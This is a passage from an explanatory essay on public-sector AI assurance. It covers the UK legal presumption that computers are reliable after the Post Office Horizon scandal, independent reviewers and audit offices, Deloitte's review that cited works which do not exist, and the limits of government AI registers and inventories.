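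The law also made the computer evidence hard to challenge. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the side relying on its output must prove that it was working. But the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the error logs and the records of known bugs, so a subpostmaster had little evidence to offer except her own word and accounts produced by the same software.

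User complaints could have revealed the pattern. One person who reports an unexplained shortfall may have made a mistake, but many similar reports suggest a fault in the system. An assurance case with a place for counter-evidence would have brought these reports together. Instead, the Post Office pursued people one by one, and many of them remember its staff saying that nobody else had the problem.

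It is uncertain how far the presumption itself was to blame. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a page on the Post Office Scandal website, says its author knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021 mainly because the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose Horizon's problems. Still, a rule that made the Post Office prove its software reliable would have given it a reason to look for those problems.

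Such a rule existed until 2000. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a computer's output was admissible only if the side using it showed that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the output inaccurate, and that the computer had either been working properly or had a fault that did not affect the output. Parliament repealed the section on the Law Commission's advice.

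### Where reform stands

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption. It proposed to cover only software-generated evidence, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of automated fraud detection, and to leave out text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. If an English benefits agency used its model's flags to prosecute a claimant, the flags would probably be covered.

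In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to a criminal justice bill that would bring back section 69, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). She withdrew the amendment but urged the government to act before the bill's next stage. By the next debate, on 10 March, members of the House of Lords expected a change to court procedure that would leave the presumption in place. Parallel Parliament records that Baroness Kidron called this a "quick fix" and asked how defendants could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

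The practical objection to going further is that many prosecutions for fraud, sexual offences and driving offences involve computer evidence, so requiring proof that the computer worked could delay many ordinary cases. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) mention the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring such proof in every case. The committee approved a narrower draft, which ministers were to discuss with the members of the Lords who had spoken in the debate.

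The draft is meant to promote compliance with admissibility conditions already in the Criminal Justice Act 2003. One of these requires proof that the information a person supplied to a machine was accurate. A court could use that condition to question what a subpostmaster's assistant typed into Horizon, but it does not cover what Horizon then did with the numbers. The draft was also missing from *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the committee signed in June. Most of those rules took effect on 5 October, and they do not change the part on hearsay, where the draft belongs. Even if the committee adopts the draft later, the presumption will remain.

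Bringing back section 69 might not be enough either. Some branches used a program called Capture before Horizon, while section 69 was still in force. Lord Beamish told the Lords in March that Capture was faulty too, and that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal against a conviction linked to it. The dispute was continuing in June (Flinders, 2026, *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*). The computer scientist Harold Thimbleby wants to reverse the presumption and require accreditation for software developers, certifiers and expert witnesses (Thimbleby, *Law reform driven by understanding computers*). This would make it harder to satisfy a court with a routine assurance that the computer was working, but training and accrediting enough people would take time.

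AI makes the old test less useful. PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project on AI in criminal justice, argues that both section 69 and the presumption are outdated for systems whose outputs are probabilities. If a court asked whether the benefits agency's model had been operating properly, the agency could truthfully answer yes, even though three-quarters of the model's flags are wrong. A sound assurance case for the model also wouldn't prove that a particular claimant had been overpaid. The agency would need evidence about her own claim, such as her payslips, to prove that.

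## Independent reviewers, auditors and public registers

An agency that writes its own assurance case needs someone else to check it. An independent review is a check by someone who did not build the system and does not own its results. Five kinds of reviewer could examine the benefits agency's flagging model, and each has a different weakness:

| Reviewer | Access | Independence | Skill | Timing | Power to compel change |
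|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reviewer outside the project | Nearly everything the agency holds | Weak: same boss and budget as the project | Knows the programme; may lack technical training | Before launch | Can refuse to sign, but senior officials can overrule |
| Paid outside firm | Whatever the contract allows | Doubtful if the agency picks and pays the firm | Can hire specialists; quality varies | When the agency asks | None |
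| National audit office | Legal right to records | Strong: reports to the legislature | Strong on audit; fewer AI specialists | Usually after launch | Recommends; legislators can apply pressure |
| Inspector general or ombudsman | Legal right to records within its remit | Fairly strong | Knows the agency and its complaints | Usually after something goes wrong | Recommends and publishes |
| The public, through registers | Only what the agency publishes | Strong | Anything from none to expert | After publication | None directly, but people can complain or sue |

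### Access and power in practice

An internal reviewer can stop a bad system before it harms anyone, but the agency's leaders decide how much the reviewer's objection counts. Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, reports that the US Department of Homeland Security now lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including those on prohibited uses. The chief AI officer could therefore approve a use even after a reviewer correctly found that the directive forbids it.

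National audit offices have more freedom. The Netherlands Court of Audit describes itself in *Findings from the focus investigation on the use of AI* (2024) as an independent High Council of State with special audit powers. But a legal right to records is only useful if agencies respect it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) spent 18 months examining how six agencies had protected their data from teams belonging to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. The audit concerned data security rather than AI, but an AI audit would depend on the same right of access. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that two agencies did not respond to requests for information about DOGE's access, and the other four gave incomplete information. One agency's general counsel disputed GAO's authority to do the audit. GAO could not determine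 how much access the teams had.

Inspectors general are watchdogs inside American departments. According to the Congressional Research Service's *SBA’s Office of Inspector General and Its Relationship with Congress* (2026), the one at the Small Business Administration (SBA) has separate funding. This makes it harder for the agency's managers to underfund the office. The president can still remove inspectors general, and in January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the SBA's.

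Outside auditors also reach few systems. If they examined ten of the 445 high-impact uses at American agencies in depth each year, they would need more than 44 years to cover them all, so most systems will only ever have internal reviewers.

### What public auditors found

The government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Netherlands Court of Audit had to write its own to audit against, which it did in 2021 in consultation with public bodies. It then used a risk analysis to choose nine algorithms from nine organisations (*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, 2022). Some were simple, such as one that helped send traffic fines to the right address. Others made part of a decision, for example on housing benefit or on whether someone was medically fit to drive.

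The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) lists the police, the migration directorate and the national identity data office among the organisations that failed. The police had not checked their crime-forecasting algorithm for bias. The other two had outsourced their algorithms without settling who was responsible for what. These gaps are serious, but an algorithm can still give correct answers when responsibility for it is unclear. The auditors chose the nine algorithms by risk, not at random, so the results don't show that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail.

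Two years later the same office did a broader but less detailed study. It asked 70 government organisations which AI systems they used or had used, and all 70 replied. They listed 433 systems, of which 167 were experiments and 120 were in use. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reports that the organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems. It also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk, which Australia's risk matrix also creates.

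This survey relied on what organisations said about themselves, so it probably missed systems that head offices did not know about. The auditors also did not test whether the 433 systems worked. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024) contains the responsible minister's answers to a parliamentary committee about the report, dated three weeks after it, but these are not evidence that any organisation went back and assessed its systems.

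In February 2025 the Australian National Audit Office judged the tax office's arrangements for governing AI partly effective. The tax office had 43 AI models in production in May 2024 and had not completed data ethics assessments for about three-quarters of its models. It agreed to all seven of the audit's recommendations. The audit is good evidence that the tax office skipped its own procedure, but it provides little evidence about whether the models treated taxpayers correctly, because it examined governance.

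Good work can also go unrecognised when staff do not document it. The US tax inspector general looked at five AI use cases at the Internal Revenue Service and found that one had documents describing how staff had tested the data, while the other four had no testing documents. Staff told the inspectors they had done the data checks. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that managers accepted that better documents would help but had not made them a priority. Even if the five cases were a random sample, the 95% Wilson interval for the share with documents would run from about 4% to 62%. The finding still matters because an auditor cannot verify an undocumented check. The tax service agreed to standardise its checks and to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the federal deadline.

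The most revealing of these audits concerns the SBA, which supports small firms with loans. Its inspector general reported in September 2026 that the agency had no finished AI strategy, had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board. The agency had also left a pilot out of its public inventory. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the agency signed a $300,000 deal with the software company Palantir in January, and that the pilot was meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general believed this was a high-impact use, but managers disagreed, even though the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent.

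The benefits agency could have the same argument about its flagging model. The inspector general could publish the disagreement but not settle it. The SBA agreed to all six recommendations, including one for a better process for identifying high-impact uses, but if the same managers run the new process, they could reach the same answer about the pilot. The inspector general will close the recommendations only when it sees evidence that the SBA has carried them out. GAO had already criticised the SBA's reporting in May, after the SBA published its first inventory two months late.

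### What happened to the Deloitte review

A paid firm can examine one system in far more depth than these auditors did, but someone has to check the firm's work too. Deloitte's 2025 review of the Targeted Compliance Framework, the Australian welfare software whose rules nobody could trace to the law, cited works that do not exist.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which commissioned the review, learned of the problem from a journalist on 22 August 2025. Emails that DEWR later released show what an academic had told the journalist. The report cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed, and an article by Carolyn Adams that also seemed not to exist. It gave the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney and cited that article to support a point about modular software design, although Carney was writing about the conditions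 attached to welfare.

On 2 September Deloitte told the Department of Finance that it had used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. DEWR had agreed to AI tools for a different job, analysing the software's code. DEWR complained that Deloitte had apologised for badly transcribed references without saying that AI was the cause.

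Deloitte delivered corrected versions on 26 September, with changed footnotes and references, a rewritten summary of the Robodebt court case *Amato*, and a new note about the AI tools used on the code. A further corrected version followed in February 2026. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), dated 14 October, the firm's chief executive admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of $97,587.11, as DEWR had demanded. This was a little over a fifth of the contract's value of about $440,000.

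Deloitte says that all its findings and recommendations survived. The check behind that statement was called an "Independent Review", but Deloitte's own chief risk officer directed it, so by the definition above it was not independent. Readers have to judge the findings by what each one rests on:

- The finding that unlawful cancellations could happen because the software left no room for discretion has the best support, since the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated separately and DEWR accepted the recommendations.
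- The findings about missing documents and duplicated code do not depend on the false references. They do depend partly on an AI tool's reading of the code. A programmer could check them by reading a sample of the same code.
- Advice that relied on academic work needs a new justification wherever the work does not exist or concerns something else.

The mistakes came to light because DEWR had published the report and a specialist read the footnotes. If the report had not been published, officials might still be relying on it. Public watchdogs run a similar risk. The inspector general at the Department of Veterans Affairs uses Microsoft's Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, documents and other inspection data (Graham, 2026, *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*). This need not cause errors if an inspector traces every finding back to the original transcript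 or document.

### Building a market for outside assurance

Britain planned to make paid review more trustworthy by improving the profession. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market and estimated that they contributed about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent third-party firms made up a relatively small part of the market. The roadmap said the market's contribution could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to adopting AI. That would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years, so the figure is better read as an ambition than a forecast.

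The plan identified a shortage of skills, limited access to information about the AI systems, and uncertainty about the quality of assessors' services. Ministers proposed to convene a group to write a voluntary code of ethics for assessors, to develop a skills framework and to set up an £11 million innovation fund. They held back from accrediting firms or certifying products, partly because the standards were immature. This was sensible, because a certificate based on a poor standard would give buyers false confidence. But a voluntary code does little to limit the influence of a client who wants a favourable assessment.

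The plan's status is now uncertain. The government's website labels it as a publication of "the 2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government". This does not mean the plan has been withdrawn, but it does not commit the present government to anything either. An agency should not base its assurance plans on a recognised profession existing soon.

The best evidence on how it matters who pays auditors comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that audited their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors paid from a central fund. Other inspectors sometimes rechecked these auditors' readings. Under the old system, auditors had systematically reported emissions just below the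 legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

This was a randomised trial with a measured outcome, and no one has comparable evidence for AI assurance. However, pollution is easier to measure than fairness. The experiment also changed several things at once, so central payment alone may not explain the whole gain. A government could still copy the design. Agencies would pay into a common fund, and an office that runs none of the systems would assign the reviewers and recheck some of their work.

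Reviewers also need a common method, or their results will depend on who did the work. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers a prototype with four parts: a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, interview questions for everyone from leaders to affected communities, a grid for rating both the process and its results, and a template for the final report. The paper uses "assurance" for a check that covers both processes and outcomes and helps a team improve, and "audit" for a check of outcomes, usually after launch.

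They tried the prototype on a large company's tool for tagging business documents and on a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the prototype was comprehensive, usable in both organisations and able to find problems specific to each system. They also found that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of a review matters. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the people who designed the method also applied it, they had no comparison group, and they did not try to show that a better process causes better results. A stronger test would give several teams of outside assessors the same system with a few known faults, then compare how many faults each team found and whether their ratings agreed.

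### What registers show

Public registers cost less than audits, and anyone can read them. Their usefulness depends on how many systems they cover and how much they disclose about each one.

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, compulsory for central government departments since 2024, requires fairly detailed records of a tool's owner, purpose, data, human oversight and risks. Coverage was poor at first. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the site for these records had only 33 for the whole of government that January.

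The Dutch Algorithm Register can be informative about a single system, as its entry on Amsterdam's welfare model shows. But the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) found that only 5% of the 433 systems, or about 22, were in it. Organisations might reasonably leave out experiments, but even if all 22 were among the 120 systems in use, the register would have covered only 18% of those.

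Australia's federal agencies instead publish transparency statements, which describe in general terms how each agency uses and oversees AI. The AI policy also requires a register of individual use cases, but it is internal. Most agencies have therefore published something, but a claimant could read the benefits agency's statement and not learn that the flagging model exists.

None of the three systems reliably provides performance figures. If the benefits agency wanted its entry to be useful, it could publish these facts:

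- version 4 of the model found 160 of 200 overpaid claims in testing;
- about three-quarters of the claims it flags are correct;
- caseworkers caught 60% of the wrong flags planted in a test;
- anyone whose payment changes can ask for a review.

Publishing a model's error rates does not show fraudsters how to avoid a flag, although revealing which facts raise a person's score might. Officials who object to publishing error rates are more likely to be worried about embarrassment than about fraud. An agency that would be embarrassed by its model's error rates should reconsider using the model.

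### A complete inventory that says little

The Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory shows that a register can satisfy the rules without being informative. In December 2023, GAO reported on the AI inventories of 20 US agencies. Five were comprehensive, and 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data. GAO told Homeland Security, among others, to add the missing information, but the department's next version still had gaps. In a separate audit, GAO found that one of the two cybersecurity uses the department had listed was not AI.

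In February 2026, more than two years after the first recommendation, GAO found that the January AI inventory from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) contained the required information. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the finding did not cover whether the systems were accurate or how they affected people.

The entry for Mobile Fortify, the app that immigration officers use to identify people from photographs and fingerprints, shows this difference. The answer to its question about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights is "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established". The entry gives no results or error rate. It also says that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), whose officers use the app, does not test or evaluate the matching models, which another part of the department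 operates. An officer could detain the wrong person because of a false match, and the entry doesn't show how often that happens.

FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes a July update to the inventory that filled in most of the missing information about safeguards but also removed some existing information. The border agency decided that a mobile identity tool for travellers was no longer high-impact, gave no reason and deleted its earlier description of the tool's safeguards. ICE moved a licence plate reader that had been in operation since September 2025 back to "pilot" and deleted its safeguard fields. The update did give a clear account of a translation tool used in immigration interviews, though the tool had been running for a year before the inventory showed it as in use.

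Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the current administration's minimal standards. This does not contradict GAO, which had checked whether an earlier version of the inventory contained the required information. For someone whom an officer has wrongly identified, whether the agencies meet the standards matters more than whether the inventory is complete.

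Some AI systems are missing from the public inventory. Lawfare reports that ICE ran about 42 AI tools in May 2024, while the public list had 23, according to internal records that advocacy groups obtained through a lawsuit. The department's inspector general found 66 uses that officials had left out of public reporting without a formal justification, EconoTimes reports. Some may have qualified for an exemption, but nobody can check that without a written reason. Readers cannot tell from a register what is missing, so an auditor needs to compare it with contracts, budgets and the software on staff computers.

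### Is auditing a ritual?

The Mobile Fortify entry fits an argument made by Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics. His book *The Audit Society* (1997) argues that auditing can become a ritual that reassures people without informing them. Real work is hard to inspect, so auditors tend to examine an organisation's system of controls. The organisation learns what they look for and produces more of it. It can get a clean report by keeping the paperwork separate from its real work, in which case the audit changes nothing, or by reshaping the work to suit the audit, which can be worse.

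Many examples from AI assurance support this criticism. Officials write "yes" on a form to confirm that monitoring exists, and agencies respond to an auditor's request for an ethics assessment by promising to complete one. The worst example is Robodebt, the rule-based Australian scheme. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined the scheme and recommended treating people better, but did not say that the debts were unlawful. Ministers then cited the report to defend the scheme, which ran for two more years. The Royal Commission later found that departments had misled the Ombudsman. An audit that accepts an agency's account of the law can do harm, because critics then have to argue against the auditor as well as the agency.

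Some audits have changed systems or helped to stop them. In 2021, Rotterdam's municipal audit office criticised the machine-learning model the city used to select welfare recipients for investigation, and the city stopped using it later that year. After the Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2025 report on the Targeted Compliance Framework, DEWR promised not to resume its paused penalties until it could show that the process was lawful. Canada's auditors phoned the tax agency with ordinary questions and exposed wrong answers that the agency's own reviews had missed and that paperwork alone could not have revealed.

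The evidence on both sides is limited. Power argued from cases, mostly in British public services and finance before modern AI, and did not measure how often audits turn into rituals. The replies rest on a few striking successes. Rotterdam may have had other reasons to stop, and DEWR had already paused the cancellations when the Ombudsman reported. Journalists are also more likely to write about an audit that ends a scheme than about one that produces a list of agreed recommendations.

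Still, reviewers in the successful cases did their own checks. The auditors in Canada created their own evidence, and in 2025 the Ombudsman compared the software's behaviour with the words of the statute, which the office had not done in its 2017 report on Robodebt. The audits that look most like ritual checked whether a document existed. An auditor at the benefits agency should therefore spend less time on the signed impact assessment and more on redoing 200 claims from the original records.

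Governments could also test whether outside audits reduce errors. The Office of Management and Budget could choose at random which of the 445 high-impact uses get an outside audit first, and compare their error rates a year later with those of the uses still waiting. The agencies would have to measure errors in the same way before the audits began, and most do not yet do this.
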